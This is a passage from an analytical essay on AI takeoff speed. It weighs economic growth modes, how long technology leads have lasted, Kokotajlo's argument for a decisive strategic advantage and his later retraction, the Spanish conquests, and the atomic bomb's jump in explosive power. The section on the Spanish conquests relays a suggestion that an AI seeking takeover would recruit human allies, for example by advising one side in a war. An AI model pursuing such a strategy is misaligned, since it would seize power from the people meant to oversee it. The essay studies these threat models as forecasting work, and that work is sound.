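
If *a* is 1, the two modes add together. A higher value makes the change from one mode to the other sharper, and a value below 1 makes it more gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Became the largest | Doubling time, flexible formula | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
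| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | (not needed) | (not needed) |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The transition to farming was sharp (*a* = 2.4), which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The transition to industry was very gradual (*a* = 0.094). In the flexible version of the model, which Hanson prefers, industry doesn't overtake the older economy until 2020. The version that simply adds the growth modes together needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time, apparently just to make the change slow enough.

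A new mode of growth can also exist for a long time before it noticeably affects overall growth. Suppose the new sector starts at a thousandth the size of the old one and doubles every 15 years, while the old one doubles every 900. The new sector takes about 150 years to catch up, and for most of that time overall growth hardly changes. Hanson found some signs of this pattern. Farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming became dominant. The number of scientific journals was doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

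These transitions were quick compared with the doubling times before them, but they all took far longer than the days or months in the foom scenario.

Hanson also tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted 22-fold growth, mostly because it put the transition to industry about forty years too late. Both forecasts were reasonable, but that transition had already begun by 1900, so the test couldn't show whether the model would predict a new one.

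### Did each have one key innovation?

Hanson concedes that one final innovation probably caused each transition, because the transitions were so short. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he adds that this innovation may have needed several others first. But he regards these as the biggest innovations in human history, so they are poor evidence about what a typical advance can do.

The origin of culture is probably the best example of one advance improving many abilities. Once our ancestors could copy one another's successful behaviour well, they could get better at hunting, making tools, raising children and nearly everything else. Hanson thinks farming sped up growth because denser, settled populations formed a connected network of trade, travel and conquest. If so, farming's broad effect came more from the society that formed around it than from knowing how to grow wheat.

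Industry is the weakest example of the three. Hanson guesses that its key innovation was science, meaning long-distance networks of experts sharing techniques, but he is least certain about this case. Crafts found that steam, the more familiar candidate, contributed very little before 1830, and the major advances in textile machinery were originally designed for other power sources.

The Industrial Revolution may not have needed a key innovation at all. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, imagined people making new goods by modifying an existing one or combining up to four. The number of goods, *M*, grows as

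*M(t+1) − M(t) = P × [α₁C(M,1) + α₂C(M,2) + α₃C(M,3) + α₄C(M,4)]*

Here *C(M,i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* goods from *M*, and *P* times *αᵢ* is the chance that a given combination produces something useful. Those chances never change, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Fifty goods can form 230,300 groups of four, while a hundred can form 3,921,225, about 17 times as many. The model therefore produces a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff.

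When *M* is large, the groups of four contribute most to growth, which then behaves roughly like Yudkowsky's feedback process, *dy/dt = y^p*, with *p* = 4. Koppl and colleagues chose their parameters to match past output and took population from historical estimates, so the close fit isn't strong evidence that the model is right. The model does show that a sudden, broad acceleration can happen without a special cause.

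### How good are the data?

Hanson used only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people in two million BC, and about half a million at a point he dated to 750,000 BC. By these estimates, the population doubled roughly every 220,000 years between those dates and, if it reached about four million by 10,000 BC, roughly every 250,000 years after that. The two rates are similar, but we can't tell from two intervals whether growth was steady within each. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

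The later figures have problems too. The economist Brad De Long calculated most of them from population estimates, so an error in population causes an error in output. If the estimate for AD 1 were wrong by a factor of two, an economy that doubled over the next thousand years could appear to have stood still or quadrupled.

Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* questioned how much we can learn from such numbers. In the discussion that followed, a researcher who had built an elaborate statistical model of long-run growth admitted the data might be too poor for the mathematics to add much to a verbal argument.

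Some people read the same history as one smooth acceleration. In David Roodman's model, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, apart from random shocks. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting in the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next four took about 600, 200, 100 and 40. By 1975 a doubling took 15 years, but the one after that took 20.

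Neither account fits this list perfectly. Smooth acceleration doesn't explain why growth stopped speeding up after 1975, and a steady farming era doesn't explain why doublings were already getting much shorter before 1765, unless industry began to have an effect very early. Hanson's simple hyperbola also had an average error of 10 percent, against less than 2 percent for his growth modes, and predicted infinite output in 2004, though it had fewer parameters to adjust. If the acceleration was smooth, farming and industry are weaker examples of a single broad advance, because no single advance has to explain the change.

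### Did they begin with a small group?

Hanson argues that even if each transition did have a key innovation, large parts of the world grew together afterwards, which is nothing like foom.

One critic replied that all three transitions began in small populations that went on to take over the world. By this account, modern humans started as perhaps a few thousand people in part of East Africa, and the other human species are gone except for some shared genes. Farming began with between 100,000 and a million people in Mesopotamia, and only a few groups of hunter-gatherers remain. Industry began in Britain with a few million people. If the world had four million people when farming began, the first farmers were between 2.5 and 25 percent of the world's population. Britain had about 1 percent of the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century.

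The critic is right that a small group with a broad advantage can displace much larger ones, so Hanson's view that everyone grows together is too optimistic. But these cases only loosely resemble foom. Farming also began independently in several other places, including China and Mexico, and many hunter-gatherers became farmers themselves. Other countries copied British industry within decades. Each founding group was also a whole society of many families, villages or firms that learned from one another, with nobody in charge.

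## How long have single projects, firms or states kept a powerful technology to themselves?

In nine well-known cases, the gap between the first holder of a technology and the second ranged from a few months to more than thirty years, with a median of about three years. A three-year lead would be more than long enough for a takeoff lasting weeks. But none of the leaders in these cases came to dominate the world, and all of them were governments or sizeable companies, whereas foom begins with a small project.

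### Four kinds of concentration

Hanson's argument is about secrecy, which has occasionally lasted a very long time. The Chamberlens, a family of doctors in London, kept obstetric forceps secret for more than a century after about 1600. The Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe for Greek fire, a liquid that burned on water, so closely that nobody knows it today. The weapon helped save Constantinople from Arab fleets, but it did not enable the empire to retake Egypt.

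A technology can also stay with one producer even when others know roughly how it works, if they lack the skilled workers, suppliers or money to build it. Copying the plans through espionage doesn't provide any of these.

Patents keep competitors out by law. Parliament extended James Watt's steam engine patent until 1800, which gave him and his partner 31 years of protection. But a patent requires the inventor to publish the idea, and a government can weaken the protection. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, it pressed aircraft makers to pool their patents, which ended years of lawsuits over the Wright brothers' design.

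Finally, invention can cluster in one country or region even when no single organisation controls it. This can give a state an advantage over other states without giving any one project an advantage over others nearby.

### How often do several people invent the same thing?

Secrecy gives little protection if someone else is about to make the same discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, studied 264 such "multiples" for a 1961 paper. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had five or more.

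The legal scholar Mark Lemley went further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), arguing that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted papers for the telephone to the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876.

A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated the missing number by imagining a thousand blindfolded people, each picking one of a thousand apples at random without removing it. The expected number of apples that exactly *k* people pick is about

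*1,000 × e^(−1) / k!*

This gives 184 apples with two pickers, 61 with three and 15 with four, which is close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. It also gives 368 apples with one picker and 264 with two or more. If discoveries work like this, about 58 percent of those made have only one discoverer, so Lemley's "almost all" would be far too strong.

Price's model is crude. It predicts only four discoveries with five or more discoverers, but Merton found 17, probably because some discoveries are much easier to make than others. It also leaves out that people usually stop looking once they hear that someone has succeeded. Merton thought that many apparently single discoveries would have become multiples if news had travelled more slowly.

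Another objection is that many of the listed multiples weren't the same invention. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas's labels were broad enough to cover quite different things. Their list includes the steamboat, for example, but the steamboats built between the 1780s and 1807 had different designs, and few made money. Thomas Kuhn studied twelve scientists who supposedly discovered the conservation of energy independently, and found that they had said different things, which others later combined into one theory. John Howells and Ron Katznelson similarly argued that Lemley had misread the history of several of his cases.

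For AI takeoff, the time between independent discoveries matters more than the number of multiples. Merton reported that the discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of his multiples, but were ten years or more apart in about a third. Two discoveries made eleven years apart still count as a multiple, even though the first discoverer would have an eleven-year lead if they kept quiet. These studies are good evidence that one project can't expect to keep an idea to itself forever, but they don't rule out its doing so for a few months.

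### How long did the leads last?

Bostrom looked at several twentieth-century technology races to estimate how far ahead a leading AI project might be. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which summarizes and discusses his chapter, the leaders were typically ahead by a few months to a few years. The first four rows of the table cover races he considered, using the dates of the tests and flights.

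| Technology | First | Second | Lead | What mainly held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | Secrecy and a difficult design |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | A more powerful rocket |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months | A more powerful rocket |
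| Intercontinental missile, full-range test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months | An earlier start on large rockets |
| Practical public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1973 | MIT, 1977 | About 4 years | Secrecy |
| Dreadnought battleship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | Nearly 3 years | Fast shipyards and cost |
| Stealth aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | About 34 years | Tacit skill and cost |
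| Chips made with extreme-ultraviolet light | ASML's machines, 2019 | Nobody by the start of 2026 | Over 6 years | Suppliers, tacit skill and export controls |
| Orbital booster landed upright | SpaceX, December 2015 | Blue Origin, November 2025 | Nearly 10 years | Tacit skill, cost and a lack of early rivals |

The nine cases aren't a fair sample. The Cold War races are famous because two superpowers were competing hard, which tends to make leads short. Stealth aircraft and the two current industrial cases attract attention because their leads have been long. Three of the rows also depend on the same Soviet missile, the R-7, versions of which launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit.

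As with jumps, the length of a lead depends on what you measure. An American astronaut reached space only 23 days after Yuri Gagarin, but he went up and came straight down without orbiting. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was nine months, 20 months or three years, depending on which tests you compare. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got some of its energy from fusion in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, but it lacked the two-stage design that allows almost unlimited power. The Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage bomb until November 1955, three years after the first American test. However, the first American device was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. The United States tested a more practical version in March 1954, 20 months before the Soviet two-stage bomb.

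Secrecy and limited computing power both made it hard to build a hydrogen bomb. *Notes on Dark Sun*, about Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, describes computing power as a major bottleneck and also mentions leaks from the American laboratories.

A developer can keep its work secret long after it has lost its lead, as happened with public-key encryption. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that people could send each other coded messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. Researchers at MIT independently invented essentially the same method in 1977 and published it, which ended GCHQ's lead, but the agency kept its own work secret until 1997. GCHQ seems to have made little use of its discovery, partly because computers were still slow. Of the nine cases, this is the closest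 to a small team with a secret breakthrough, and the team gained almost no power from it.

Britain gained a lead with HMS Dreadnought, a battleship whose steam turbines and uniform battery of heavy guns made older battleships look obsolete. The idea wasn't secret, and the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships. Britain was first because it built Dreadnought in little over a year, and it had finished several more by the time Germany's first dreadnought entered service. But Dreadnought also devalued Britain's large fleet of older battleships, which made it easier for Germany to compete.

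### Why have some technologies become harder to copy?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli used the dreadnought as their example of easy imitation in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They compared Germany's quick response to it with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. China's attempt was much slower, even though Germany faced serious obstacles and China had the advantages of a globalised economy and extensive cyber-espionage.

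Their explanation is that weapons have become far more complex. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about a thousand lines of software, whereas the F-22 has about 1.7 million. Adding parts also creates many more ways for them to interfere with one another. A machine with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Engineers learn to manage these interactions through years of failed tests, and much of what they learn is tacit, meaning it's hard to write down. A country that steals the blueprints still has to gain most of that experience itself.

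Stealth fits this explanation well. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book with equations for how radio waves scatter from edges. A Lockheed engineer used them in the 1970s to design an aircraft that radar could barely detect. The United States kept its aircraft secret until 1988, and the Soviet Union never put a stealth aircraft into service, even though the theory had been published there.

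But two carefully chosen cases can't show that imitation has become harder in general. China now has hundreds of its own stealth fighters, and a rival can sometimes counter a weapon without copying it, for example by building better missiles to attack the airfields. Complexity also matters less when someone can steal a technology in working form. A thief who copies a finished computer program benefits from the developer's trial and error, but doesn't gain the ability to design the next version.

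ASML, a Dutch company, has a lead in a civilian technology for much the same reasons as the makers of stealth aircraft. It is the only company to have sold machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the smallest features of advanced computer chips. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, then focuses it with extremely smooth mirrors. ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, so a competitor would have to match several firms at once. Nikon built experimental machines but gave up. In 2012 the chipmakers Intel, TSMC and Samsung also helped fund ASML's research, which would have been hard for one company to pay for alone.

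The Dutch government hasn't let ASML ship these machines to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but hadn't yet made working chips. China was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML's lead over a Chinese competitor could therefore last about a decade.

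But ASML doesn't keep the benefits to itself. It sells machines to competing chipmakers, who sell chips to thousands of other companies. ASML could raise its prices or refuse a customer, but it can't make products such as phones itself. Grace similarly argues that an AI system could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage if many people controlled copies of it.

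SpaceX uses its own technology much more. In December 2015 it landed the first stage, or booster, of a rocket that had launched satellites into orbit, and in 2017 it flew a used booster. The company broadcast its landings, so they were not secret. An experimental American rocket had already taken off and landed upright in 1993. Blue Origin landed a booster a month before SpaceX did, but its rocket was too weak to reach orbit.

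The lead lasted partly because most of SpaceX's competitors weren't trying to catch up. Many doubted that reuse would save money, and Europe designed its next large rocket to be thrown away. By the time they changed their minds, SpaceX had years of experience and its own satellite network, which needed regular launches. Blue Origin landed an orbital booster in November 2025, and the boosters of two new Chinese rockets crashed during landing attempts the following month. At the start of 2026, SpaceX was still the only company to have relaunched a booster that landed this way, and it had done so hundreds of times.

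### How concentrated is invention by country and continent?

The leads above were in particular technologies. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly inventions of all kinds have been spread around the world. They used language models to search English Wikipedia for articles about technological innovations and record when and where each one first worked. They found 54,079 innovations, starting with an ancient hunting weapon and ending in 1999.

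In almost every period, a single continent accounts for more than half of the innovations. That continent was Africa in the earliest periods, and Asia, Europe or the Americas at different times since. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries have accounted for half, with less than 10 percent of the world's population and less than half of its output.

Wikipedia might exaggerate the achievements of English-speaking countries, so the researchers compared their counts with patent applications from 1970 to 1999. English-speaking countries didn't have systematically more Wikipedia innovations than their patents would suggest. This supports the counts for recent decades, but it doesn't test whether Wikipedia's contributors have overlooked inventions from medieval India or Africa. The counts also give a minor gadget the same weight as the transistor.

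Income is much more evenly spread across countries than invention. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across countries divided by the average, has been around two for innovations per person since 1500, while for output per person it has stayed below one. Canada and Australia became rich while inventing relatively little. Between roughly 1950 and 2000, output per person grew about elevenfold in Japan and about sixfold in China, though both countries produced only modest numbers of innovations.

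Buera and colleagues attribute this to the spread of ideas between countries. When the leading country invents more, other countries tend to grow faster afterwards. But some benefit more than others, and in their model, obstacles to adopting foreign technology explain nearly nine-tenths of the differences in output per person by 1900.

Patents don't seem to be the main cause of the concentration, because discoveries in mathematics are also highly concentrated and nobody can patent a theorem. The researchers think it is more likely that inventors do better near other inventors. The leading countries keep changing, though this effect might be expected to reinforce a lead indefinitely. Britain produced an extraordinary number of innovations per person during the Industrial Revolution, then stagnated while the United States overtook it.

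These figures partly support Hanson. One country has often produced a large share of the world's inventions, but the inventions came from many firms and individuals, and other countries adopted them. The figures also suggest that innovation can be unevenly shared even when nobody is keeping secrets.

### Has a lead been enough to dominate?

Christiano shared Hanson's doubt that a small group could out-innovate the rest of the world. In a 2014 guest contribution to Grace's discussion, he added that such a group will usually do better by selling its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Grace gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who would probably gain little by trying to use it to take power alone.

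Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the world. Even then it would have the equivalent of only $10 trillion, around an eighth of world output at the time. One reader objected that the team wouldn't need to outproduce everyone if it could steal, or if it needed to overpower only the world's main armies. Christiano replied that the team would then have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that governments would be more likely to seize a very productive company's assets than the company would be to seize theirs. He did see a danger that a company could go from 0.01 percent of the world's wealth to 90 percent if it owned a lot of some resource that suddenly became far more important.

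States start from a much larger base than single projects or firms. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. These gaps lasted years even though, as Shulman (2011) notes, the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it. He argued that if AI greatly sped up progress, gaps like these would let the leading state secure a monopoly far more easily than the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly.

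The value of a lead also depends on the technology. According to *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, people remember the nuclear race because a country either has the bomb or it doesn't. For most technologies, the country that comes second has a slightly worse version for a while.

### Kokotajlo's argument from past leads

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could come to dominate even without a sudden jump. He assumed, following Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would then gain a decisive strategic advantage, although it might choose not to use it.

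He began with military power. Chess players use Elo ratings to predict who will win, and the stronger player's expected score is

*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

where *d* is the difference between the ratings. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91 percent. Kokotajlo claimed that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had a lead of at least 400 points over the whole world of thirty years earlier. The best wooden fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete about ten years later because of iron-hulled steamships. He concluded that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.

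If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years' worth would take between about four months and three years, and technology companies today are sometimes that far ahead of their competitors. Kokotajlo thought that an AI project could keep such a lead for a few years by relying on money from investors, a parent company or a government instead of selling its discoveries. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions.

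He used this to explain why Britain didn't dominate the world in the same way during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to stop its technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Secrets can leak from thousands of places in an entire economy, and Britain would have had to keep them for decades. An AI project might need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

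Kokotajlo imagined the leading project's advantage shrinking to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That range is too high, because if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. The project would have the thirty years he thought necessary only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

His military comparison is also open to question. Germany's forces in 1939 would have easily defeated any army of 1910 in a battle, but the world of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel or spare parts to keep their tanks and aircraft going for long. Winning battles is also only part of taking over. In 2001 the United States had at least a thirty-year lead over the Taliban in most kinds of weapon, but the Taliban were back in power twenty years later.

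The thirty-year figure comes from large countries, so it may be far too low for a company. A project that keeps its AI secret could also fall behind in spending. If companies that sell their AI grow tenfold in three years while the project's budget stays fixed, its spending power relative to theirs will fall to a tenth of what it was.

Other projects could also form a coalition and share discoveries only with one another. Kokotajlo replied that this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be a single project with a decisive advantage. The second reply weakens his conclusion, since a coalition of many companies or states is very different from one small project.

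### The mistake

Kokotajlo largely withdrew the argument in early 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had realized that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time, an error none of his critics had noticed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world discovers 30 important ideas a year and one project has 90 ideas that nobody else has. The others would need three years to catch up. If everyone then discovers ideas ten times as fast, the same 90 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 900 secret ideas. Keeping a three-year lead during a tenfold acceleration is therefore about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one at normal speed, which no country managed during the Industrial Revolution.

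The original argument does work if every project relies only on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Bostrom had a similar situation in mind when he argued that a project starting slightly earlier could be far more capable by the time it finished.

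If the leading project makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, most of what speeds it up also speeds up its rivals. Its lead in capability grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. So the share of progress that happens inside the leading project matters more than the size of its initial lead. Kokotajlo thought that if one company did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for the 30 percent.

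One reader thought the original title was still true, because a gradual takeoff could still give someone a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed, but said his main argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, at least for a takeoff spread across many projects. He still believed that leads of a few months to three years were fairly common, and that such a lead would be enough if a project could keep it while progress accelerated. He noted that Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and political campaigns. He admitted he was still confused, because his model made takeovers look unlikely even though history seemed to him full of them.

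### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca Empire with fewer than 200 men. Several people in Grace's discussion debated whether these events show that a small group with better technology can defeat millions of people. Those who thought so argued that the Spanish success was probably more than luck because it happened twice.

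The Spaniards had steel weapons, horses and guns, but they also had a great deal of help. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed many of its people, including the new emperor. An epidemic may have killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs, and Spanish reinforcements joined his original 500 men in 1520.

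The Spaniards took much longer to conquer regions where there was no single empire to capture. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, more than 170 years after the Aztecs' defeat, although the Spaniards had the same kinds of technological advantage there. This suggests that politics and disease greatly affected how quickly the Aztec and Inca empires fell.

Kokotajlo thinks the local allies make the comparison with AI stronger. In a comment on Grace's post, he argued that an AI trying to take over would also look for human allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war and ending up in charge of the winners. He is right that a small group can gain control of a large society without being stronger than all of it. But it took many people in Europe and Asia centuries to develop the steel, guns and ocean-going ships that Cortés used, and other Europeans had them too. The conquests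 therefore show what a small group could do with a lead that much larger societies had built up, but they aren't an example of a small group creating such a lead by itself.

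## Has any advance been sudden, broad and concentrated at once?

No known advance was clearly sudden, broad and concentrated at once. Among modern technologies, the atomic bomb probably comes closest. It was an enormous jump, and for four years only the United States had it, but it made the country better at just one thing. Human culture may have come closer still, though the evidence is too limited to be sure.

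### How big was the bomb's jump?

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, beginning with gunpowder, the record rose from about 0.5 to 2. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500.

If the earlier progress was exponential, the logarithm of the record rose by ln(2/0.5)/1,000, or about 0.00139 a year. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 would take

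*ln(4,500/2) / 0.00139 ≈ 5,600 years*

If progress instead followed a straight line, the record rose by 0.0015 a year, and the same gain would take about 3 million years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats progress as exponential and gives a jump of about 7,000 years. Rounding can account for the difference from 5,600, since the same formula gives almost exactly 7,000 with 1.8 instead of 2 and the 1,142 years from 800 to 1942 instead of a thousand. The bomb's exact power matters much less, since doubling it would add only about 500 years to the first estimate. The paper's two alternative models, a straight line and an exponential curve that ignores early gunpowder, both give more than 3,000 years.

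Weapons kept improving quickly afterwards, and by 1960 the best were 5 million times as effective as TNT (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). The first bombs had multiplied the record by about 2,000, and the next fifteen years multiplied it by another 1,000.

### Why were there no feeble nuclear bombs first?

Chemical explosives get their energy from the bonds between atoms, while nuclear ones get it from the nucleus, which stores far more. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT has 4.6 megajoules, and compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel she listed, has 142. Uranium can release about 80 million, and even the weakest nuclear source on her list has more than 580,000, so engineers had nothing between chemical and nuclear energy to use on the way.

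A better source of energy doesn't guarantee a jump, because the first machines to use it may be very inefficient. Grace's example is the jet-propelled car, which was only slightly faster than other cars at first. She thought nuclear weapons were different because they need a critical mass. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Too many neutrons escape through the surface of a small lump, so the reaction dies out, and a bomb with too little uranium doesn't produce even a weak explosion.

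A reader objected that weak nuclear explosions are possible. If the chain reaction starts too early, it blows the bomb apart before much energy is released. The United States also later built a weapon, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still more than 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. It's also unclear whether a weak bomb would have been any easier to make in 1945. Uranium and plutonium were so scarce and expensive that nobody had much reason to use them on a weak prototype.

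Critical mass explains only a small part of the 7,000 years of progress. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than seven years before the first test. Grace pointed out that if bombs had improved gradually over those years, they would still have gained about a thousand years of progress every year. Critical mass helps explain why the improvement came on a single day, but it was so large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones and because fission was discovered so late.

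AI is often compared to nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky, for example, has compared self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, which does little until it reaches a critical size and then reacts very quickly. His comparison is about what happens inside one pile. Grace warned against treating the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons as support for it. She saw nothing in AI that was obviously equivalent to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

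### How much did it cost?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts American spending on the bomb at $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. The government spent $15 million of this in the first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three, after British results helped persuade it that a bomb was practical. At its peak, in 1944, the project used 0.4 percent of national output and employed about 125,000 people.

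Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to industrial plants. About 60 percent paid for the complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which mainly separated out uranium-235, the isotope that makes up just 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Scientific work accounted for only 8 percent of the spending, although good physicists were also in limited supply. A small team could not have built the bomb in secret, however clever its ideas.

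The first nuclear bombs were probably no cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that making one more bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 prices, or $111,000 if development costs are spread over the nine bombs built by mid-1946. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price is from 1920 and excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

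An attack also requires aircraft and crews. One nuclear bomb needs one plane, while the equivalent in ordinary bombs needs many, as Grace noted in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015). In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano roughly estimated that atomic bombing, including development, cost about as much per death as firebombing during the war and about a tenth as much by 1950. On his figures, the large gain in value came from several years of mass production.

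One theory of gradual progress says that people build a thing as soon as it is barely worth building, so nothing suddenly becomes a great bargain. Grace didn't think the atomic bomb was good evidence for this theory, although it seems to fit because it was a huge advance at a huge price. Nobody had considered building one earlier and decided to wait until it was cheaper. Most physicists didn't think it was possible until shortly before the project began.

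### How broad was it?

The atomic bomb let one aircraft destroy a city, but it didn't make the United States better at gathering intelligence, occupying territory or designing aircraft, and it didn't help anyone invent the next bomb. The same physics later led to power stations and medical isotopes, but engineers had to develop each separately, and Christiano doubts that nuclear power was a major jump.

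The bomb gave a country a single ability. It could be considered broad in a political sense, because a country can bring a threat to any negotiation, but a threat works only where the other side believes it.

### How did one country keep it for four years?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years even though all five major powers of the Second World War had tried to develop a bomb.

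The basic ideas behind nuclear weapons were never concentrated in one country. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, but Lev Landau thought of it independently in the Soviet Union a year later. When the discovery of fission became public in January 1939, three more physicists saw the possibility within about a week of each other. One of them, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, published his team's results despite Szilard's objections. Scientists in the American programme overlooked an essential point for two years, until British scientists explained that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons.

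Secrecy and luck slowed some of the other countries' nuclear programs. A reactor needs a material such as graphite to slow its neutrons, but German scientists mismeasured how strongly graphite absorbs them, perhaps because their samples were impure. They relied on heavy water, which was very hard to get. In the United States, Szilard had persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his work on graphite. Soviet physicists did publish the right answer in 1940, but the Germans don't seem to have noticed.

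The biggest difference between the American and Soviet projects was commitment. In 1943, the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, while the American one was building entire factories.

By one Soviet estimate, Soviet spies supplied 10,000 typewritten pages of intelligence, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, so without them the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years.

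Attempts at secrecy sometimes gave information away. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of well-known physicists had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project. The first edition mentioned that by-products can poison a reactor, meaning they absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. The second edition left the sentence out, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised it was important.

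Perhaps the most valuable secret was that an atomic bomb would work. Governments had hesitated to spend so much on something that might fail, and Hiroshima removed that doubt. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

Ord thinks key ideas leaked from the American and British nuclear weapons programmes between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. The monopoly on the bomb lasted longer than most of the secrets because a country that knew how to make a bomb still had to find uranium and build the plants.

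### Why didn't the monopoly bring domination?

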